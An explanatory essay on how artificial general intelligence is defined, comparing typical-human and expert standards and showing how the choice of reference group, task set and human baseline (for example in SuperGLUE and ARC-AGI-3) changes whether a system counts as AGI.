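# Defining Artificial General Intelligence: Matching a Typical Human or Exceeding Human Experts

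## What a definition of artificial general intelligence has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence system that can do a wide range of mental tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only recognises faces. Researchers have used the term widely since the early 2000s, and several of the largest AI companies now name AGI as their goal. They disagree about how wide the range of tasks must be and how well the system must perform them. Most definitions set both requirements by comparing the system with people, but they differ on which people to compare it with.

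Two observers can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, if they hold it to different standards. For example, a system might write better than most people but worse than a professional writer, and make mistakes in long sums that a pocket calculator would get right. Its writing counts in its favour under a typical-human standard, which requires a system to do about as well as the median person across most tasks. The same writing falls short under an expert standard, which requires a system to match or exceed skilled specialists across most tasks. The arithmetic errors are harder to judge. A calculator never makes them, yet nobody thinks a calculator is generally intelligent, and *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) points out that people routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines. The errors therefore matter only if the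 people in the comparison would have avoided them, which depends on who those people are and arguably on whether they have a calculator too.

### The four choices

A definition that compares a system with people has to specify four things. The task set is the collection of tasks used in the comparison, and the reference class is the group of people the system is compared with. The required level is how well the system must do relative to those people. Since no system does equally well at everything, the definition also needs an aggregation rule for turning results on many tasks into one verdict.

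Everyday descriptions of AGI tend to leave out most of what a definition has to specify. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three unspecified parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The median adult, the well-educated adult, the domain expert and the whole human population all give different thresholds, so a claim that a system outperforms "humans" has no definite meaning until the person making it specifies which humans.

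Suppose nine adults and one AI system take a test with four tasks: writing a letter of complaint, summarising a report, drawing up a work rota and doing long sums. This test is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the nine adults' results are its human baseline. On the letter, the adults score 31, 38, 44, 50, 55, 61, 68, 80 and 92. The median is the middle score, 55. The system scores 70. Its percentile is the share of the reference class that it equals or beats, here seven of the nine adults, which puts it at the 78th percentile.

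| Task | Adults the system equals or beats | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 7 of 9 | 78 |
| Summary | 8 of 9 | 89 |
| Rota | 6 of 9 | 67 |
| Long sums (adults use calculators) | 1 of 9 | 11 |

Suppose that the three best letter-writers, who scored 68, 80 and 92, write for a living. If the reference class includes only them, the system's score of 70 beats one of the three and falls below their median of 80, although its letter hasn't changed. The required level has just as large an effect. Compared with all nine adults, the system reaches the median on three of the four tasks but the 90th percentile on none.

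The aggregation rule determines how much the system's weak result on the sums matters. The average of the four percentiles is 61, well above the middle of the group, but the lowest, for the sums, is 11. The system therefore meets a definition that requires median performance on "most" tasks but not one that requires it on "all" tasks. Testing conditions can reverse that failure. If the adults had no calculators and the system then equaled or beat six of the nine on the sums, it would exceed the median on every task.

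Majumdar puts the same dependence into mathematical form. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over tasks $\tau$, in effect a statement of how much each task counts, and let $\Pi(\tau, A; B)$ be the performance of system $A$ on a task within a budget $B$ of computation, memory, examples, time and outside tools. One way to score generality is the average:

$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[\Pi(\tau,A;B)]$$

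Another is the highest level $\theta$ that the system reaches on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the tasks:

$$G_{\mu,\delta}(A;B) = \sup\{\theta : \mathbb{P}_{\tau\sim\mu}(\Pi(\tau,A;B)\ge\theta)\ge 1-\delta\}$$

With the percentiles in the table as the performance measure and equal weight on each task, the average is 61. If the sums count for half the test, it falls to about 44. If a system may fail a quarter of the tasks ($\delta = 0.25$), the second formula gives 67, because the sums are excluded. If it may fail only a tenth, the sums count again and the result is 11. Majumdar proves that even an arbitrarily small shift in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status if tasks it fails lie close enough to the original mix. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI that specifies no tasks, measure or budget is undefined rather than false.

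Breadth and level are still separate dimensions, as Musser (2026) treats them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models, programs that learn to predict text, were barely articulate but general. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, give similar examples. Google's search engine has recalled more facts than any person for at least a decade, and Excel computes complex financial equations instantly, but no one describes either as AGI. Ordinary software can therefore score at a superhuman level on a test that contains only one task.

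### How far recent definitions fill them in

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies these choices more fully than most definitions do. Its reference class is the well-educated adult. Its task set excludes physical skills and covers ten broad abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. These abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10% of an "AGI score", and a score of 100% means AGI.

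As a measure of progress, the score is an average. As a definition, it works like an all-tasks rule, because a system can reach 100% only by earning full marks on every ability. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, scored 57% overall. It earned nothing for long-term memory storage, but it earned the full 10% for reading and writing and the full 10% for mathematics, so better mathematics could not have raised its total. Researchers often call such an uneven ability profile "jagged".

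Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), at the AI company Google DeepMind, leave different details unspecified in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They grade systems in levels, and the level they consider closest to most earlier ideas of AGI requires performance at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" limits the comparison to people who have the ability in question, so a test of English writing would leave out adults who are not literate and fluent in English. The comparison group and the required performance are therefore fairly definite. But Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that the scheme doesn't specify the tasks, the number of tasks that separates a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish how well people do.

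In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) later announced a Google DeepMind framework with a three-stage protocol. It tests AI systems on a broad range of cognitive tasks, collects human baselines on the same tasks from a demographically representative sample of adults, and then locates each system within the spread of human results. The earlier scheme compared systems with skilled adults instead, and on a task that few people have learned, the two groups could have very different medians.

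The reference class also needs a date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places AGI at roughly the median individual performance of "today's humans". It specifies today's because better technology and education make people more capable, so a threshold tied to human performance in general would keep moving.

### What the early wordings left open

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about how new technologies could upset the military balance. Gubrud meant machines that could "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence, such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. The machines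 did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace one in these tasks.

Those jobs require training, so the list could imply a fairly demanding reference class. Gubrud did not state one, and the definition compares the machine with "the human brain" without accounting for differences between brains. Gubrud also doubted that a machine would only match humans. It would not tire, it would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and its owners could copy it rather than spend 20 years educating each new one. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", Gubrud wrote. On this view, the bad arithmetic in the opening example is a minor defect, because the system's makers could attach a calculator.

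Bostrom (1997) named a comparison group in December of the same year, defining superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

Gubrud's phrase spread through the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did not get it from Gubrud. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond" and had no good title. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative; he concedes in a MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that name in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only later.

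The name "artificial general intelligence" was partly polemical. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it appealed to researchers who felt their field had narrowed to systems for single tasks, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, regards it as "a pejorative" for everybody else's research. Both uses required only a contrast with narrow systems, so nobody had to say how good a general system must be. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but conceded that "general" was a problematic word because no real intelligence is totally general. Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris and colleagues observe that this wording leaves open both "what tasks?" and "which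 people?".

Also in 2005, Nils Nilsson, a leading figure in early AI research, proposed something much closer to a measurement. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the passage. Nilsson wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test" that AI programs would pass by being able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. He took the jobs from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500, according to the slides for his later lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson 2008). The sample he printed includes dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal, geographer and marriage counsellor. His test therefore counts physical work, which Legg and Goertzel do not.

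The employment test has an explicit set of tasks and an explicit rule for aggregating results, the share of jobs. "Acceptably" sets a rough required level, though employers' ideas of acceptable work may differ a good deal from one job to the next. The test has no single human reference class, because an average person could start some of the jobs immediately while others take years of training. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that automating all those jobs was far too difficult, and replied that "humans do all of those things". Humans do them collectively, but no individual could do more than a small part of the list. A machine that passed in full would therefore have a wider range than any person, but might only equal each worker at their own job.

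Other practical tests of the period have the same ambiguity, since the choice of task determines which humans the machine is compared with. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists the employment test alongside a "coffee test", in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which it must enrol at a university and earn a degree. Most adults could pass the coffee test, but only graduates have passed the student test.

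Fletcher and Khan find that the best-known company definitions of artificial general intelligence don't specify which humans a system is compared with. These definitions, including the wording in OpenAI's charter about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, could refer to the best human at each task, a randomly chosen human or an average over everyone.

### Why the wording matters in late 2026

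For a long time the answer mattered little, because no system came near any of these thresholds. By late 2026, AI systems could solve research-level mathematics problems, write software and operate computers. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. OpenAI reports that a more capable internal model generated a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that GPT-6 Astra then formalised and checked it. Some industry leaders have declared that AGI is here, without naming a definition or a test.

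The term now has financial and legal consequences as well. Fletcher and Khan describe a partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI in which independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Some government strategies and policies on AI refer to AGI, and Mitchell warns that the choice of definition could change how officials apply them.

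## The case for the typical human as the standard

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, is the best-known advocate of judging AGI by what ordinary people can do. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that by AGI he meant "better than typical human performance" on nearly every mental task people can ordinarily do, and that he thought it was not too far off. He added that some people now wanted to set the bar "so high that most humans wouldn't pass it", which he took as a sign of how far the field had come. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted the post and disagreed, saying that people should expect a machine to be more reliable than the average person.

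### What Legg and Altman mean

Also in 2023, Legg gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a weaker requirement than the one on Twitter. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said that an AGI has to do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do", and perhaps others. Most adults can follow the plot of a film, so a machine that follows it adequately meets the podcast requirement for that task, but to meet the Twitter requirement it has to follow the plot better than a typical adult does.

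By December 2025 Legg was calling this threshold "minimal AGI". In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he argued against lowering it because a system below it would still fail at things we expect people to be able to do. He also argued against a much higher bar because many people we consider generally intelligent couldn't meet it. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, expected full AGI three to six years after it.

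Legg would test for minimal AGI in two phases. In the first, the system attempts a large set of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, on which typical human performance is already known, and a single failure disqualifies it. In the second, a team that may look inside the system spends a month or two, or longer, searching for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If the team finds none, Legg would call the system AGI for practical purposes, since nobody can write a complete list of what people can do.

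Few people would pass this test. A team with two months to study one ordinary adult would surely find some everyday task, perhaps reading a map or remembering faces, that most people can do and this person can't. Legg's procedure therefore has the same flaw he criticizes in other definitions, unless the testers ignore isolated weaknesses and count only the lack of a whole kind of ability.

A standard based on ordinary people is not necessarily easy to meet. The AGI Society records that in September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Legg told the Financial Times the same month that it was too early to say so. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, also reports on an essay that Legg published with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika to launch the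 institute. They define AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and write that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks. This wording is less clear than Legg's earlier definitions. Einstein's brain was a human brain too, so "all the cognitive capabilities" could mean either minimal or full AGI.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, equated AGI with "a median human that you could hire as a co-worker" in New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023). On a podcast the year before, he had described a system that could do whatever "you'd be happy with a remote coworker doing just behind a computer", including learning to be a doctor or a very competent coder, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*.

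The median human probably could not do those jobs. In *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, Miessler pointed out in January 2023 that the median IQ is 100 and that a solid programmer, attorney or scientist needs more, perhaps 120. About nine people in ten score below 120 on a standard IQ scale, so on Miessler's estimate they would fall short of a bar that Altman places at the median. Miessler thinks Altman means a solid performer, well short of a Mozart, whom an employer could train to do anything.

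Surveys of AI experts have used a definition with a similar difficulty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces it to Müller and Bostrom (2016), who define "high-level machine intelligence" as able to carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". A typical human can't carry out most professions at all. Taken literally, the definition would let a machine qualify as a surgeon by operating only as well as a randomly chosen adult. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant the typical surgeon, which is a much higher standard and uses a different reference class.

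### Why most people would have to qualify

The main argument for the typical-human standard is that people are the clearest examples of general intelligence we have. Most people are not experts, so a definition that requires expert ability would exclude most of these examples.

The argument is strongest against definitions that require a system to do anything a human can do. Because "a human" includes the best physicist, the best novelist and the best chess player, these definitions require genius in every field at once, a standard no human has ever met. People who use such a definition can present AGI as a human-level milestone and then call it remote because machines lack abilities that almost no humans have.

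Are people really the right examples to start from? Legg did not always think so. His early work used a purely mathematical measure, in which the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is its expected success $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ in each computable environment $\mu$, added up over all of them, with simple environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. That length depends on which computer runs the program, and the mathematics doesn't determine which computer to use. If an environment takes 10 bits to describe on one machine and 20 on another, its weight drops from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. Legg told Patel that the most natural way to make this choice was to look to human intelligence in a human-like environment. We know that human intelligence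 is possible and, because it has changed the world, that it is powerful. A machine that matched it would matter economically and philosophically.

Legg had good reasons for choosing people as the reference point, but the formula did not require it. One of those reasons also does not fit the typical person well. Human intelligence has changed the world largely through specialists, institutions and knowledge built up over centuries, and a typical adult working alone has little of that power.

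Most people are not experts, but a standard of beating the median on every task would also exclude many people. No more than half of people can do better than the median on any one task. If ten tasks drew on unrelated abilities, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all ten, and only 11 in 1,024 would beat it on at least nine. Real abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be higher, but Legg's Twitter definition, read strictly, still excludes many people, probably most. The podcast wording is better because it requires only things that people can typically do. It still needs to allow some failures, because if 95% of people can do each of 50 unrelated tasks, only about 8% can do all 50.

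The argument also doesn't show that the bar belongs at the median. If a definition has to include most people, the bar must be below expert level, but it could be below the median too, since an adult at the 20th percentile is also generally intelligent. The "well-educated adult" standard of Hendrycks and colleagues excludes some generally intelligent people, though fewer than an expert threshold does. Legg goes no lower than the typical person because a system below that level would fail at things we expect of people. That reason depends on our expectations and doesn't show that a less able person lacks general intelligence.

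Some advocates of the standard avoid choosing a single point by using three grades:

| Grade | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Baby AGI | Solve unfamiliar problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average |
| Weak AGI | Reason about as well as a person, but perhaps without long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning |
| Strong AGI | Do everything the average person can do on a computer |

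On this scale, a system that equals the best humans counts as a weak form of superintelligence, so the scale still distinguishes experts and geniuses from typical humans. The first baby AGI was either GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, or one of the early "reasoning" models that followed it, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

The grades come with a warning that if the first named milestone is set at the level of genius, people can keep saying "not yet" while machines pass ordinary human ability, and the public will be unprepared for what comes next. That worry was reasonable when machines most clearly lacked the ability to do the hardest intellectual work, but it fits late 2026 less well. OpenAI's models have now solved a famous problem in mathematics, while Legg still withholds the AGI label because of failures at basic tasks. If the typical-human standard requires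 success on every ordinary task, it can hide progress as much as a genius-level standard can.

### Achievement, danger and unfamiliar problems

Some critics argue the reverse, that a definition is useless if it does include most humans. They point out that nearly everything interesting humanity has done was beyond most people alive at the time. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* makes the point more practically, arguing that beating randomly selected humans isn't very interesting because employers fill most jobs with people who specialise in them.

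Legg accepts most of this. He told Google DeepMind's interviewer that the typical person isn't a Mozart or an Einstein, and that minimal AGI wouldn't necessarily revolutionise the world. He considers it important historically, as the moment when machines first belong in a similar category to ourselves. He thinks other people came to define AGI by its effects, such as economic growth, because they originally pictured it as decades away and transforming society.

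The disagreement is therefore partly about the purpose of the term. Comparing a machine with a typical person is enough to judge whether it has the same broad kind of ability as people, but is of little use in judging whether it can replace a firm's engineers. Todd's objection shows that the typical-human standard is a poor guide to economic value, but not that an ordinary person lacks general intelligence.

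The two purposes may differ less in practice than they seem to. Legg expects that while developers fix the remaining weaknesses, the same systems will match and then exceed professionals in areas such as coding and mathematics. If he is right, the first machine to match typical people at everything would be far better than them at many things.

Other critics argue that using "AGI" for a machine on a par with an average office worker changes the meaning of a term that readers already associate with catastrophe. For years people read that AGI might kill everyone, and those warnings did not describe a machine like this.

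Defenders of the typical-human standard reply that the warnings about AI mostly concerned superintelligence. Bostrom used that word for the danger, and AI 2027, a widely read scenario of AI catastrophe, attributes extinction to superintelligent systems. *From AGI to ASI* also distinguishes AGI from superintelligence, which it describes as more capable than large organisations of humans. It suggests that reaching human-level AGI may not be the single transformative step that people imagine.

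The reply is right about the vocabulary, but a machine at the typical human level could still do harm. As Gubrud noted in 1997, a machine does not tire and its owners can copy it. A million copies of a machine that matches a median worker could do a good deal of harm, or good, that one such worker could not.

Todd worries that declaring AGI early, rather than setting a high bar for it, will lull the public. He calls insisting that AGI is already here "rhetorically deflationary", because people will look around, see that life is much the same, and conclude that AGI was never a big deal. Neither side offers evidence of how people react. Todd reports that only about 10% of the public know what AGI stands for, which suggests that the definition affects public alarm less than either side assumes.

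Another objection is that general intelligence is the ability to work out how to do unfamiliar things, so a system that has learned to do a great many things may still lack it. Supporters of the typical-human standard mostly agree, and baby AGI is defined by this ability. But they disagree with critics who demand it at the level of a genius, since ordinary people work out unfamiliar things all the time. Legg gives the example of a new employee, who isn't expected to know everything on arrival but has to learn the job over time. In late 2025 he named this kind of continual learning as one of the main things AI systems lacked.

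The objection does reveal a gap in the simpler definitions, though. Most people don't know the rules of chess, so a machine could match the median person at chess without being able to play. Yet we would expect an AGI to play a passable game. One way to fix the definition is to compare the machine with a median person who has had a month of training in the task, or whatever training is appropriate, and to give the machine the same instruction. This fits Altman's co-worker, who is valuable because of what they can learn. But the more training the definition allows, the closer it comes to an expert standard. A month is enough for passable chess, whereas a surgeon trains for many years, and a median person who managed to complete that training would be a specialist.

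### The reaction to "median human"

Altman's phrase drew hostile reactions in 2023. Elizabeth Weil, who wrote the New York Magazine profile, cited it as an example of Altman being "tone-deaf", and noted that many others in the technology industry use it too. Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Insider that comparing AI even to the idea of median or average humans was "a bit offensive". According to IBTimes UK, the artist Jon Lam saw "Eugenics/classist vibes" in the remark and accused AI executives of using dehumanising language so that nobody would care about the people whose livelihoods they meant to destroy.

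In a Futurism report, which The WinePress (2023) reprinted in *Technomaniac Sam Altman Of OpenAI Says He Intends To Replace Normal People*, Mittelstadt also calls the median person "an intentionally vague concept" and says that AI research has no "concrete measurable comparison of human intelligence". He objects to inferring intelligence from performance because doing so credits a mechanistic model with comprehension or reasoning. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, was less critical, telling Insider that AI systems could already perform at basically the level of a typical human and that this was not problematic in itself, but that people become touchier, with some good reason, when the talk turns to intelligence.

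Whether Altman's phrase is demeaning has no bearing on where the threshold for AGI should lie. If he had said "typical adult" instead, fewer people might have minded, but every AI system would have been classified the same way. Lam's objection is really to the replacement of workers, and it would apply just as well to a machine that replaced only experts. It may be a good reason to choose other words or to oppose the project, but not to move the threshold. Mittelstadt's point about comprehension doesn't count against the threshold either, as long as the definition requires only performance and nobody claims that meeting it proves understanding.

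The charge of vagueness is fair, at least against Altman's version of the definition. Altman named no tasks, population or test, and no actual person is at the median in everything. But Mittelstadt offers no evidence that the vagueness was intentional, and the idea of a median is not itself vague. The median score on a particular task is an ordinary statistic, like the 55 for the nine letter-writers earlier. Legg's version is less vague because it includes a procedure and a way for a system to fail. But the procedure can't begin until somebody has established how people typically perform on thousands of tasks.

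## Which human counts as typical, and how the choice changes a score

Researchers who test a machine against the typical person have to decide what "typical" means. "Median human" can refer to the median result on each task, one person who is average overall, or the median person after some training. A system can pass one of these thresholds and fail another.

### Three meanings of "median human"

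Suppose five people take tests of map reading, mental arithmetic and writing.

| | Map reading | Arithmetic | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 40 | 50 | 180 |
| Ben | 30 | 85 | 60 | 175 |
| Chloe | 50 | 55 | 90 | 195 |
| Dev | 65 | 70 | 20 | 155 |
| Eve | 60 | 20 | 70 | 150 |
| Median | 60 | 55 | 60 | 175 |

Ben has the middle total, so he is the average person of the five, but he reads maps worse than the other four. Suppose an AI system scores 50, 60 and 65, for a total of 175, the same as Ben's. The system fails only on maps if it has to match the median on each test, but only on arithmetic if it has to match Ben's scores.

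None of the five people reaches the median on all three tests. Adding tests makes this harder still.

The earlier figure of one person in 1,024 for ten tasks holds only if the abilities are unrelated. If they are positively correlated, the share is considerably higher. Suppose that each of a person's ten scores is the sum of a general part, which is the same for all ten skills, and a specific part, which differs from skill to skill. If all these parts vary independently and follow the same bell curve, any two skills have a correlation of 0.5. With each part measured from its average, a person reaches the median on everything if the general part plus their weakest specific part is at least zero. This happens when the general part, with its sign reversed, is lower than all ten specific parts. These eleven numbers are independent and follow the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be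 the lowest, and one person in 11 reaches the median on everything. The share falls to about one in 27 with a correlation of 0.3, and rises to one in two if all ten tests measure a single skill.

Even at a correlation of 0.5, ten people in eleven fall below the median on at least one ability. The list of medians is still a usable threshold, but calling it the level of an ordinary person is misleading.

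People who are close to average on everything are rarer still. In 1952 Gilbert Daniels, who studied body sizes for the US Air Force, compared 4,063 men with the average on ten measurements, such as height and chest size. None was near the average on all ten. If a quarter of men are near the average on each measurement, and the measurements are unrelated, only about one man in a million will be near it on all ten. Body measurements are related, which makes a match on all ten more likely, but Daniels still found nobody. His result applies only partly to AGI, because he ruled out men who were far above average, while a person who is brilliant at arithmetic still counts as reaching the median in it.

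Legg's test for minimal AGI uses the list of medians, since it compares the system with typical human performance on each task separately. Altman's "median human that you could hire" sounds more like Ben, because an employer hires one whole person and can accept weak map reading for the sake of the arithmetic, leaving the map reading to somebody else.

An employer also trains people, so the third meaning of "typical" is the median person after training. A month of practice might raise Ben's map reading from 30 to 60. But people learn at different speeds, so the median person before training may not be the median person afterwards. A researcher who wants this threshold therefore has to train a whole sample and take the median of their later results, which costs much more than testing them once.

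### Who is in the comparison group

All of these thresholds depend on which population is measured. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* argues that people differ so much in their ability at any kind of mental work that there is no "human level". Majumdar adds that people also differ in culture, education and access to tools, and calls human-level intelligence "a sociological comparison" that can't serve as a definition. These are fair objections to using "human level" on its own, but the median score of a specified population on a specified task is still a definite number.

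The choice of population can change that number a lot. Suppose that 30 out of 100 adults can't write English and score zero on a letter in that language. The bottom half of the group then consists of those 30 and the weakest 20 of the other 70. A system that matches the median of all 100 would write worse than about 50 of the 70 who can write English, which puts it at roughly the 29th percentile of those 70. If 60 of the 100 couldn't write English, the median score would be zero, and a system could match it by submitting a blank page.

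Morris and colleagues compare systems only with adults who have the skill in question, so nobody in the sample hands in a blank page. Training everyone first would also prevent blank pages, but the sample would still include people who never wanted to learn the skill and people who learn it slowly. For a skill people usually choose to learn, such as chess, the median after a month's training would probably be lower than the median among people who already play.

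People can agree on the reference human and still disagree about whether a system is AGI. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up under a definition based on task performance. Hendrycks and colleagues also use the well-educated adult, but the claim failed under their definition because it requires the whole range of that adult's abilities, not just many of them.

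### How researchers measure the people

A definition can specify exactly which humans to compare AI with and still end up with a poor human baseline. The best-documented examples come from tests of language understanding. By 2023, AI programs had beaten the human baseline on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a widely used set of English-language tests. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) traced where the human scores came from in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*

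For six of the tasks, SuperGLUE's creators hired online workers, gave them a short training phase, and kept only those who did at least as well as the median worker. For 100 questions per task, they then counted the majority answer of five workers as the human answer. On one task, those 100 questions were 3% of the test used to score the programs.

Selecting workers and pooling their answers tend to push the baseline above a typical person's score. If five workers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. On a task about word meanings, the researchers averaged individual scores instead of pooling answers and got 80%, while the best programs scored just under 78%. Pooling the answers there too would probably have widened the human lead.

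Other choices may have lowered the baseline. Workers on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may help explain why programs beat them so easily. On another task, four people got 18.2% of the two-choice questions wrong. Some of the official answers were also mistaken or debatable. A program can learn accidental patterns in such questions from its training examples, which a person reading them for the first time can't do. The study doesn't measure how much any of this changed the scores, so we can't tell whether a program that beat the SuperGLUE baseline was above or below the median adult.

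More recent benchmarks differ just as much in which people they test. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software that helps AI systems act in visual environments, describes the people tested for four of them.

| Benchmark | Who the humans were | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| GameWorld | Two computer science graduate students | Each attempted all 170 tasks |
| Baby Vision | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | Each answered all 388 questions |
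| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online, average age 39 | Played games; the median score is the reference |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public | About ten people tried each game, once |

For GameWorld, *VISTA* uses the less experienced of the two students as its reference for first-time human play, so "human" in that comparison means one person.

People can also do badly at tasks that researchers expect them to manage. In *Game2Player* (2026), 15 volunteers had ten minutes per attempt at unfamiliar video games, and they succeeded on 51.8% of their first attempts at each task. A system that succeeded 60% of the time would beat that average while failing two tasks in five. However, the comparison favours the AI systems, because they paused the game before every move while the volunteers had to play in real time.

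A reader can judge these differences only if researchers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, recommends that developers state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also recommends reporting what resources the participants could use and how their test differed from the AI's.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns human play into a score

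ARC-AGI-3 is a good example of how these choices affect a score, because its makers published much of their human data and changed the human baseline soon after launch. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released the benchmark in March 2026. It has 135 short games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must work them out by trial and error.

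To get a human baseline, the foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it paid participants at least $115 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, lasting up to 30 minutes. The foundation left out sessions in which people rushed through with little effort. It kept a game only if at least two of about ten people completed every level.

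The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI system takes, $a$, compared with a human baseline, $h$:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Squaring the ratio is meant to penalise systems that find the solution by trying everything. A system that uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline already gets the maximum of 115%. The equation in the technical report also squares the cap, which would allow 132%, but the report's text and ARC Prize's scoring rules both limit a level to 115%.

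The score for a whole game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on, because the later levels are harder. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system finishes. In a game with five levels, the weights total 15, so a system that matches the human baseline on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth scores 10/15, or 66.7%. A system that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each scores 25%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

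### From the second-best player to the median player

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, its human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score for each level was capped at 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026 the foundation changed the baseline to the median player on each level and raised the cap to 115%.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. First, in at least one level, an early choice that players had to make blindly could rule out the shortest solution. With a baseline as strict as the second-best player's result, one unlucky choice could then dominate the score. Second, a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%, because the cap kept the good levels from offsetting the bad one.

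Suppose the second-best player finishes a level in 10 actions, the median player in 20 and an AI system in 25. The system scores $(10/25)^2$, or 16%, under the old baseline. It scores $(20/25)^2$, or 64%, under the new one for those same 25 actions.

The effect on real scores was much smaller at first, about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems, according to the foundation. AI systems at the time rarely got past the early levels, and an unfinished level scores zero whatever the baseline. The change matters more for systems that finish most levels, as the best ones did by the autumn.

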